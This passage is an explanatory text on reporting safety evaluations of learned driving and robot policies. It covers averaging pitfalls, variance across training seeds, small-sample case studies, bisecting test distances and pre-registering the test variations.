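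Something similar happened in a real study, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). Tetteh and Fleming trained driving policies with an extra reward whenever an image model rated the scene as safe. They compared these policies with a standard safe-learning method in three MetaDrive simulator settings, with increasingly dense traffic and larger maps. Their main safety measure was the share of episodes in which the accumulated safety cost exceeded four times the allowed budget.

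| Setting | Episodes per method | Standard method | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 250 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 500 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The new method looks better than the standard method when all 900 episodes are pooled (24.0% against 27.1%), but worse when the three settings are given equal weight (26.7% against 23.9%). Tetteh and Fleming avoid both averages and claim an improvement only in the hard setting. They also warn that some of this improvement may come from policies that hardly move. In that setting, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no safety cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method.

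### If a second training run does worse

Now suppose the original results stand, but the team trains a second copy with a different seed and runs it through the same 300 variations. The second copy collides in 78 of them and leads the baseline by 4 points, with an interval from about −1 to 9. The first copy is still safer than the baseline, because the second result doesn't change what happened in the first copy's 300 episodes. But the team can no longer say that its training method reliably produces safer policies.

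Combining the results into 118 collisions in 600 episodes would hide that one copy had almost twice as many collisions as the other. Treating the two copies as a sample gives an average lead of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from −70 to 91, which is too wide to be useful. The report should give both results and state that more training runs are needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* asks even authors with three seeds to report a range and say that it isn't a confidence interval.

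Tetteh and Fleming's results in the hard setting show how much a single run can mislead. They trained ten copies with each method, using the same ten seeds. The new method's rate was 42 points lower than the standard method's with seed 456, but 26 points higher with seed 789. It was lower with nine of the ten seeds, and by 12.2 points on average. When they trained five more copies of the new method, those copies averaged 27.6% instead of 19.4%, which would cut the average difference to 4 points. They conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise. That seems right for the hard setting, though the second batch makes similar claims based on one or two seeds look very weak.

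### With only 10 or 20 episodes

Some teams can't run 300 episodes, for instance because they test on a track. They can still learn a lot if they stop trying to estimate a rate.

A test this small works better as a set of case studies. The report can leave out percentages and give each episode its own row, with the starting conditions, what the car did, whom it hit and how fast. Kress-Gazit and colleagues include a sample report like this. Two robot policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, and they succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, too small a difference to show which was better. But they failed in different ways. The first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it in six attempts. The second picked it up every time, but in six attempts it then put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

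Six grasping failures against none would give a p-value of 0.02 in Fisher's test. Because the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, they should confirm it on new data, but the developers can already use it to decide what to work on.

Graded measures provide more information from each episode, as they did in the robot comparisons by Snyder and colleagues. In a driving test, researchers can use impact speed and the distance left after stopping.

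Researchers can also learn more from a small number of runs if they choose the variations one at a time. Suppose they have ten runs of the braking baseline with the child. Ten random distances between 10 and 23 metres might produce four collisions, which would give an interval for the collision rate of 17% to 69%. Instead, they can run one episode at each end of the range, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the longest distance with a collision and the shortest without one. After eight midpoint tests, they know the critical distance, 14.8 metres, to within about 5 centimetres. They can then calculate the collision rate for the whole range, 37%, or for any other range.

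This works only if the outcome is repeatable and changes just once along the range. A learned policy might stop for a child at 15 metres and hit one at 18, so a few runs should test distances well away from the boundary.

Small tests can also establish that a behaviour exists. One episode is enough to show that a policy can steer into oncoming traffic to avoid a cyclist. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving programs in CARLA on gaps of different widths between two parked cars. Four of the widths were too narrow to pass safely, and each program drove each of those three times. Three programs, including the learned model TFv6, stopped in all 12 runs, and two others, including SimLingo, hit the parked cars in all 12.

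Twelve runs at four widths are too few to give a precise rate, but they clearly show that these programs behave differently. The usual driving score would have hidden this, because SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked widths and TFv6 averaged 39.1.

Researchers can choose the case studies they like, which weakens case studies as evidence. A team with ten episodes should therefore, before the first run, write down the ten variations or the rule for choosing the next one, and then publish all ten episodes.
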